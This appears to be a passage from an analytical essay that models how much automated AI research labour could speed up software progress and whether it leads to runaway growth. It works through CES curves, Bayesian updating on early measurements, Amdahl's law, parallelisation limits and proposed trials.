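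Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round of improvement takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. Redesigning the tools around a model can take seconds, but better pretraining takes months and a new chipmaking technology takes decades. The quick rounds improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of gains if everything else stayed the same. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while rounds got shorter, continue at a fast but constant percentage rate once they could get no shorter, and level off near some limit. If each round brought the same percentage gain and could be cut from six months to a minimum of two weeks, progress would become 13 times as fast and then stop accelerating.

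Forethought accounted for retraining by assuming that a company uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs. Each time the pace of progress doubles, the length of a run has to halve. In a typical simulation where progress accelerates, software then has to double six times before the pace doubles, instead of five. Adding retraining changed the probabilities by no more than about two percentage points. But the rule sets no minimum length for a training run. By the time the pace had risen tenfold, a three-month run would have to finish in nine days, and Ord objects that at some point runs can't get any shorter. A company could put off the problem by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, though nobody knows how much that would help.

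Compounding can also stall because some parts of the software reach their limits before others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels that already use half of a chip's theoretical capacity and so can become at most twice as efficient. If AI is best at improving parts like these, where tests are quick and need few resources, there could be what they call a growth spurt, in which progress surges and then stops because it is held back by the parts AI improves more slowly.

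### What a threefold start can become

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, doubling the first speed-up doubles the pace at every later stage, but doesn't change how many times the pace will double. That number depends on r, λ and the distance to the limits. The table shows the highest pace a company would reach from two starts under their update rule, with λ at 0.3 and no minimum generation time. The limits are 11 orders of magnitude of effective compute away, or about 73 doublings of labour if each doubling of effective compute is worth quadrupling the workforce.

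| r at the start | Highest pace after a threefold start | Highest pace after an eightfold start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 1.6 | 11 | 29 |
| 2.4 | about 90 | about 230 |

At Forethought's central r of 1.2, compounding adds only about a quarter to the pace before r drops below 1. This is just enough to turn an eightfold speed-up into a tenfold one, but a threefold speed-up never reaches fourfold. For threefold to become tenfold, r has to start at about 1.6, and the increase takes about a year. Forethought's range gives a 37% chance of an r that high. With Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute, all their central estimates are far below 1.6. The figures in the bottom row are implausibly high, since a pace of 90 means that software doubles roughly every day, and it is hard to see how new models could arrive that quickly.

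*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In this model, raising the baseline pace of research speeds up progress but doesn't change whether improvement amplifies itself, which depends on a ratio much like r. A company can therefore make rapid progress without any self-amplification, and a self-improvement loop that has started to amplify can look like ordinary progress for some time.

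The first speed-up and r are linked, because both depend on how much labour contributes when compute is fixed. Forethought's simulation draws them independently, but if 900 times the labour brings only a twofold speed-up, r is probably low too. If σ is below 1, labour's share shrinks as labour grows, so r would fall during the acceleration even if software were far from its limits. The simulation leaves this effect out by setting σ to 1.

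Early measurements of the loop would be of limited help in predicting whether growth will run away. Ord points out that this depends on returns at levels of software that nobody has reached yet, and high returns now could fall later. Even growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months would not show that a runaway was under way, since that pattern could continue indefinitely without growth ever becoming infinitely fast. Ord adds that AI progress could be dangerous without a runaway, because a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

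## What a threefold increase in labour reveals about a tenfold speed-up

Suppose a company triples its research labour, keeps its experimental compute fixed, and finds that its software progress becomes 1.7 times as fast. If we ignore compounding, whether AGI would then bring a tenfold speed-up depends on the curve that links labour to the pace of progress. The candidate curves are almost identical at the start.

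The table compares three of them, all from the CES formula with a labour share of 0.5. A ρ of −0.4 is close to the estimate for American manufacturing. Forethought prefers a ρ between −0.2 and 0, where 0 gives the power law.

| Labour (today = 1) | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.63 | 1.68 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
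| 900 | 4.8 | 10 | 30 |
| 2,500 | 5.1 | 12 | 50 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

The power law's speed-up is only 6% higher than the one with ρ at −0.4 when labour triples, but 71% higher when labour grows thirtyfold. Under the power law, software progress becomes ten times as fast with 100 times today's labour. With ρ at −0.2, that takes about 810 times today's labour, and with ρ at −0.4, progress never becomes more than 5.7 times as fast, however much labour is added.

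Two of the rows match cases for which people have guessed the speed-up. Forethought's interviewees considered 900 times the labour, and their direct answers implied about a tenfold software speed-up, which is what a ρ of −0.2 gives. Greenblatt's best guess for 2,500 times the labour is a twentyfold speed-up, which lies between that curve and the power law. Both are guesses, so they show which curves these people find believable rather than which one is right.

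### How little a measured 1.7 changes

Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two curves after a measurement are the odds before it, multiplied by how much better one curve predicted the result than the other. Suppose the measured speed-up is 1.7 with a standard error of 0.3, and errors follow the usual bell curve. Each curve then gets a score of

exp[−(1.7 − predicted speed-up)² ÷ (2 × 0.3²)]

where 1 is a perfect prediction. The scores are 0.97 for a ρ of −0.4, 1.00 for −0.2 and 0.99 for the power law. Someone who gave each curve a one-in-three chance beforehand would now give them 32.8%, 33.6% and 33.5%. Someone who was 60% confident in the ρ of −0.4, and split the rest equally, would still be 59.5% confident.

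At threefold labour, the standard error would have to be below 0.05 to favour the power law over a ρ of −0.4 by ten to one, which is unrealistic. At thirtyfold labour, a measurement of 5.5 with a standard error of 1 would favour the power law over a ρ of −0.4 by 14 to 1, though its percentage error is about the same as that of 1.7 ± 0.3. It would favour the power law over a ρ of −0.2 by less than 3 to 1, so even thirtyfold labour might not settle whether there is a ceiling.

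These calculations overstate how much a threefold increase reveals, because they assume that the company knows labour's share is 0.5. With a share of 0.555 and a ρ of −0.4, trebling labour gives the same speed-up of 1.73 as the power law with a share of 0.5. But the speed-up then has a ceiling of 7.6, while the power law has none. A single measurement at threefold labour, however precise, can't determine both the share and ρ.

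The company also has to know that its labour has tripled. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday in August 2026, but its effective labour could have been from 1.4 to 3 times what its people supplied alone. If OpenAI had measured a speed-up of exactly 1.5, the power law would put labour's share at 0.37 for threefold labour and 1.2 for 1.4-fold labour. A share of 1.2 is hard to believe, since it would mean doubling the labour more than doubled the pace on the same chips. But any share from 0.37 to about 1 would fit the measurement, and shares in that range imply very different speed-ups at a thousand times the labour.

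### What an early result can rule out

A disappointing early result would be much more informative. If tripling labour made progress only 1.1 times as fast, labour's share would have to be about 0.1. The ceiling on the speed-up would then be about 1.3 times if ρ is −0.4, or about 1.7 times if ρ is −0.2. Under the power law there would be no ceiling, but a tenfold speed-up would take more than 300 billion times today's labour.

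A clear early speed-up makes a tenfold one more plausible, because it is evidence against the possibility that labour hardly matters. The table includes that possibility alongside the three curves, with all four equally likely before the measurement.

| Labour share and ρ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Probability before | Probability after measuring 1.7 ± 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, ρ = −0.4 | 1.3 | 25% | 4% |
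| 0.5, ρ = −0.4 | 4.9 | 25% | 31% |
| 0.5, ρ = −0.2 | 10 | 25% | 32% |
| 0.5, power law | 32 | 25% | 32% |

The chance that 1,000 times the labour gives at least a tenfold speed-up rises from 50% to 64%. Nearly all of this rise comes from the fall in the top row. Even if the measurement had ruled out the low share completely, the chance would have risen only to about 67%, because the curve with a ceiling of 5.7 would be as likely as before relative to the other two.

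How far an early 1.7-fold speed-up should shift someone's view depends on the starting odds, which are invented here. It should change little for someone who already believed that labour mattered a good deal. It should move a sceptic who expected AI researchers to spend most of their time waiting for chips, though that sceptic can still argue that a ceiling will keep the speed-up below tenfold.

A curve doesn't need a ceiling to keep tenfold out of reach. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a formula for technological progress in general in which the pace rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Starting from today's pace with the same initial slope of 0.5, such a curve is

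speed-up = 1 + 0.5 × ln L

which gives 1.55 at threefold labour, well within the error of a measured 1.7. At 2,500 times the labour the speed-up is only 4.9, and reaching tenfold takes 66 million times.

### Greenblatt's twentyfold, worked backwards

The reasoning can also run the other way, from a belief about AGI to the early result it implies. For 2,500 times the labour to give a twentyfold speed-up under the power law, the exponent has to be

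ln 20 ÷ ln 2,500 = 0.38

and trebling the labour then gives 3^0.38, or about 1.5. Someone who shares Greenblatt's guess should therefore expect a modest early speed-up. An early figure of 1.5 would be no reason to lower their estimate for AGI.

It also wouldn't give anyone else much reason to adopt that estimate. If trebling the labour gives a 1.52-fold speed-up, the ceiling on the speed-up is about 14-fold if ρ is −0.2 and about 4-fold if ρ is −0.4. A curve that bends has to start more steeply to reach a twentyfold speed-up at 2,500 times the labour. Trebling the labour would have to give a 1.8-fold speed-up if ρ is −0.2, and a 2.1-fold speed-up if ρ is −0.4.

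The effect of trebling labour also depends on whether researchers become faster or more numerous. With the penalty that Greenblatt and Lifland apply to parallel work, the 2,500-fold increase counts as only 162-fold, so the exponent for effective labour has to be 0.59. Researchers who worked three times as fast would then speed up progress 1.9 times. Three times as many researchers would provide only 1.4 times the effective labour (3^0.3) and speed up progress 1.2 times.

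That gap is far wider than the one between the three curves at threefold labour. Today's agents mostly add parallel labour, so a speed-up as low as 1.2 times from tripling agent labour could be compatible with a twentyfold speed-up from AGI. Early results that don't separate extra workers from faster ones could easily lead us to over- or underestimate the speed-up from AGI.

### Research that more workers can't divide

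The CES curves bend gradually from the start, but a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once could bend the curve much more suddenly.

Trammell illustrates such a limit with engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No matter how many of today's engineers join the project, they won't double productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once, but someone would have to build it first.

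Trammell calls tools for dividing up research work and combining the results "parallelisation technology". Anthropic's "agent teams", which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example. In this model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the parallelisation technology. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, which would explain why we can learn so little from history about the limit set by parallelisation technology.

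Suppose the power law holds with an exponent of 0.5 until a company has 30 times today's labour, after which more labour adds nothing. Tripling the labour then gives a speed-up of 1.73 and multiplying it by ten gives 3.2, exactly as if there were no limit. But multiplying it by 2,500 gives only 5.5. Even a perfect measurement taken below 30 times today's labour could not reveal this limit.

The limit can rise as coordination improves. In the example, it would have to rise from 30 to 100 times today's labour to allow a tenfold speed-up. Trammell distinguishes three possibilities for the long run:

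- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, it makes no difference, and the conventional models hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

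The slowest of these cases rules out runaway growth but not a tenfold speed-up, because growth could hold steady at ten times today's rate.

Automation could also speed up research without adding researchers. Trammell expects individual AI systems to become more intelligent much faster than people can, and notes that they presumably won't leave to found rival companies. Groups of AI systems are currently much less diverse than human teams, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Further training might make the AI groups more diverse than human teams. A speed-up from today's agents would include little of these benefits.

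### Tasks that AI can't do

Before AGI, people still have to do some of the work. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, Amdahl's law gives

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies this to scientific research. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the research as a whole gets done about 1.65 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up only to 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67.

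That 1.65-fold speed-up is almost the same as the one from tripled labour on all three CES curves. But this company can gain little more until AI can do more of the tasks, so its early result would be misleadingly promising.

A tenfold speed-up is very hard to achieve under Amdahl's law. Even if AI can help with 95% of the work, it has to be 19 times as fast as people, and if it can help with 99%, it has to be 11 times as fast. Beyond a certain point, automating another task helps far more than speeding up the ones AI already does.

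AGI would remove this limit, but experiments would still need time and compute. Early results could therefore understate what AGI will do. A company where AI handles 40% of the work may be limited to a 1.67-fold speed-up one year and move much faster once AI can do the rest.

The transition could still be slow. In a model by Tadepalli, if the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks eventually determine the overall pace.

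*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic but compatible result, that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. That simulation lets higher economic output fund more research, so it doesn't show what a company could do with a fixed stock of chips.

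Amdahl's law is pessimistic because it assumes that every task is needed in fixed proportions. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), a draft on how AI changes the way people use their time, compares it with two other assumptions. Suppose AI makes tasks that take up 10% of people's time five times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, output rises by 9%. If people keep spending 10% of their time on those tasks, it rises by 17.5%. If they can easily replace other work with the faster tasks (an elasticity of substitution of 2), it rises by 40%.

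Jones (2025) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. If a company reports only a speed-up, outsiders have to guess which of these factors produced it, and therefore whether to expect further speed-ups.

### Results from a company that hasn't adapted

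Early results can also be too low because companies need time to learn what to do with extra labour. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) distinguished technologies that firms can simply adopt from ones that require new kinds of organisation and further inventions. AI research agents look like the second kind, as the code-review bottleneck at Anthropic suggests.

A small change in the speed-up measured early on makes a large difference to the speed-up predicted for much more labour. Suppose a company trebles its labour and measures a speed-up of 1.4 after three months. A year later, with the same amount of labour, it measures 1.7 because it has changed how its teams work. Under the power law, the first figure implies an exponent of 0.31 and an eightfold speed-up from 1,000 times the labour, while the second implies an exponent of 0.48 and a 28-fold speed-up.

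Reorganising could also move ρ closer to 0, though a company might not see the benefit until it had far more labour to use. If ρ rose from −0.4 to 0, the speed-up from trebled labour would rise only from 1.63 to 1.73, while the speed-up from 2,500 times the labour would rise from 5 to 50.

But early results can also be too high. Companies may first give agents a backlog of easy improvements that nobody had time to make, and progress slows once those are done. Cunningham and colleagues list quickly diminishing returns from AI's work on algorithms among the best arguments against acceleration. Companies can tell these effects apart by continuing to measure the pace of progress while labour and compute stay constant. If the pace keeps rising, the company is probably still adapting, and if it falls soon after a surge, the early gains probably came from a backlog.

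### Trials that vary compute as well as labour

If a randomised trial like the one Cunningham and colleagues propose only trebled labour, the curves would be nearly identical and hard to tell apart. The trial could avoid this by also cutting some teams' compute. A team with three times the labour and a tenth of the compute has 30 times the usual labour per chip, and at that ratio the curves differ clearly.

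| Labour | Experimental compute | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.63 | 1.68 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The figures give each team's pace of progress relative to a normal team, with a labour share of 0.5. If teams' results vary by the same percentage in every group, telling the power law from a ρ of −0.4 takes about 80 times as many teams in the top row as in the middle one. Using both rows also solves the problem of the unknown labour share, because a ρ of −0.4 with a share of 0.555 matches the power law in the top row but not in the middle one.

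The bottom row checks the CES formula's assumption that trebling both inputs trebles the pace. Teams that have to share ideas or compete for the same easy improvements may fall well short of that. If they do, the other two rows need correcting before anyone fits a curve to them.

A team with a tenth of the compute might be unable to run even one near-frontier experiment. If progress depends on such experiments, as in the second estimate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the team could do far worse than the table predicts. That result would be useful, but the company would then have to repeat the trial with milder cuts to estimate the curve.

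A long trial would also be a problem, because the teams' discoveries would change the inputs. If raw compute is the scarce input, algorithms that are three times as efficient let a team run three times as many experiments on the same chips, so labour per experiment falls back to its level before labour was tripled. If near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, better algorithms make no difference in Whitfill and Wu's model, because the algorithms improve the efficiency of research and the final training run equally. The trial should therefore record the number and size of experiments as well as the chips.

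### Asking managers about small trades

A company could ask its managers what increase in compute they would value as much as 10% more labour. This is close to the choices they make when they set budgets, whereas asking about having twice as many researchers calls for implausibly precise answers.

If the labour share is 0.5 today, the answer should start at 10% on every curve. Under the power law, it stays at 10% however much labour the company adds. With ρ at −0.2, it falls to 8% at threefold labour and 5% at thirtyfold. With ρ at −0.4, it falls to 6.4% and 2.6%. At threefold labour, the answer differs much more between the curves than the speed-up does, because extra labour starts to lose value long before the total speed-up levels off.

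Managers may exaggerate whatever their own team lacks, so it would help to compare their answers with how the company spends its money. Spending shares match the elasticities only if the company minimises its costs, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if it doesn't, the shares reflect what the company believes each input is worth. Labour here includes AI researchers and the chips that run them. Under the power law, labour's share of spending would stay at 50% as labour became abundant. With ρ at −0.4, the share would fall to 39% with three times as much labour and 20% with thirty times as much.

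Outsiders can't check this yet. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on running AI for research. Chan and colleagues call the voluntary reporting by AI companies incomplete and uneven, and suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report the pace of algorithmic progress and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

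### Repeated measurements as labour grows

Agent labour is growing quickly, so a company could also measure its speed-up each time its labour doubles, to see whether each doubling adds as much as the last. The table gives the percentage rise in the pace of progress from three separate doublings, with a labour share of 0.5 and fixed compute.

| Increase in labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | Power law |
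|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| From 4 to 8 | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| From 16 to 32 | 17% | 27% | 41% |

In practice, compute grows along with labour and ideas get harder to find, so a company would have to correct for both. If it ignored the growth in compute, it could mistake a curve with a ceiling for the power law. If it ignored the growing difficulty of finding ideas, it could infer a ceiling that didn't exist.

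METR's survey of technical workers is a partial model for such measurements. However, respondents gave their estimates for 2025, 2026 and 2027 all at once, so two of the three relied on memory or prediction. Asking the same people again each time labour doubled would be better.

The survey also asked how people divide their time between activities. Repeating that question would show how strongly the slower tasks limit overall output, by a method that Cunningham describes. Suppose coding takes up half of researchers' time and AI makes it four times as fast. If researchers need coding and other work in fixed proportions, coding falls to 20% of their time and output rises 1.6-fold. If coding still takes up half their time, output doubles. If it grows to 80% because they have found many more uses for code, output rises 2.5-fold.

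Trammell suggests testing much larger increases in labour by giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Each group would have the same amount of time. If all the groups started from the same code, ideas would be equally hard to find for all of them, so any falling returns would come from the agents getting in each other's way. Researchers could find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, then test whether better coordination tools raise it.

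Such a trial could compare one agent with a thousand, without waiting for a company's workforce to grow that much. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked their models of research only against growth of a few per cent a year, so any evidence from increases this large would be valuable. But NanoGPT is so small that the trial would mainly measure the limits of coordination. It wouldn't test how well a thousand agents would do if each useful experiment needed a large share of the company's chips.
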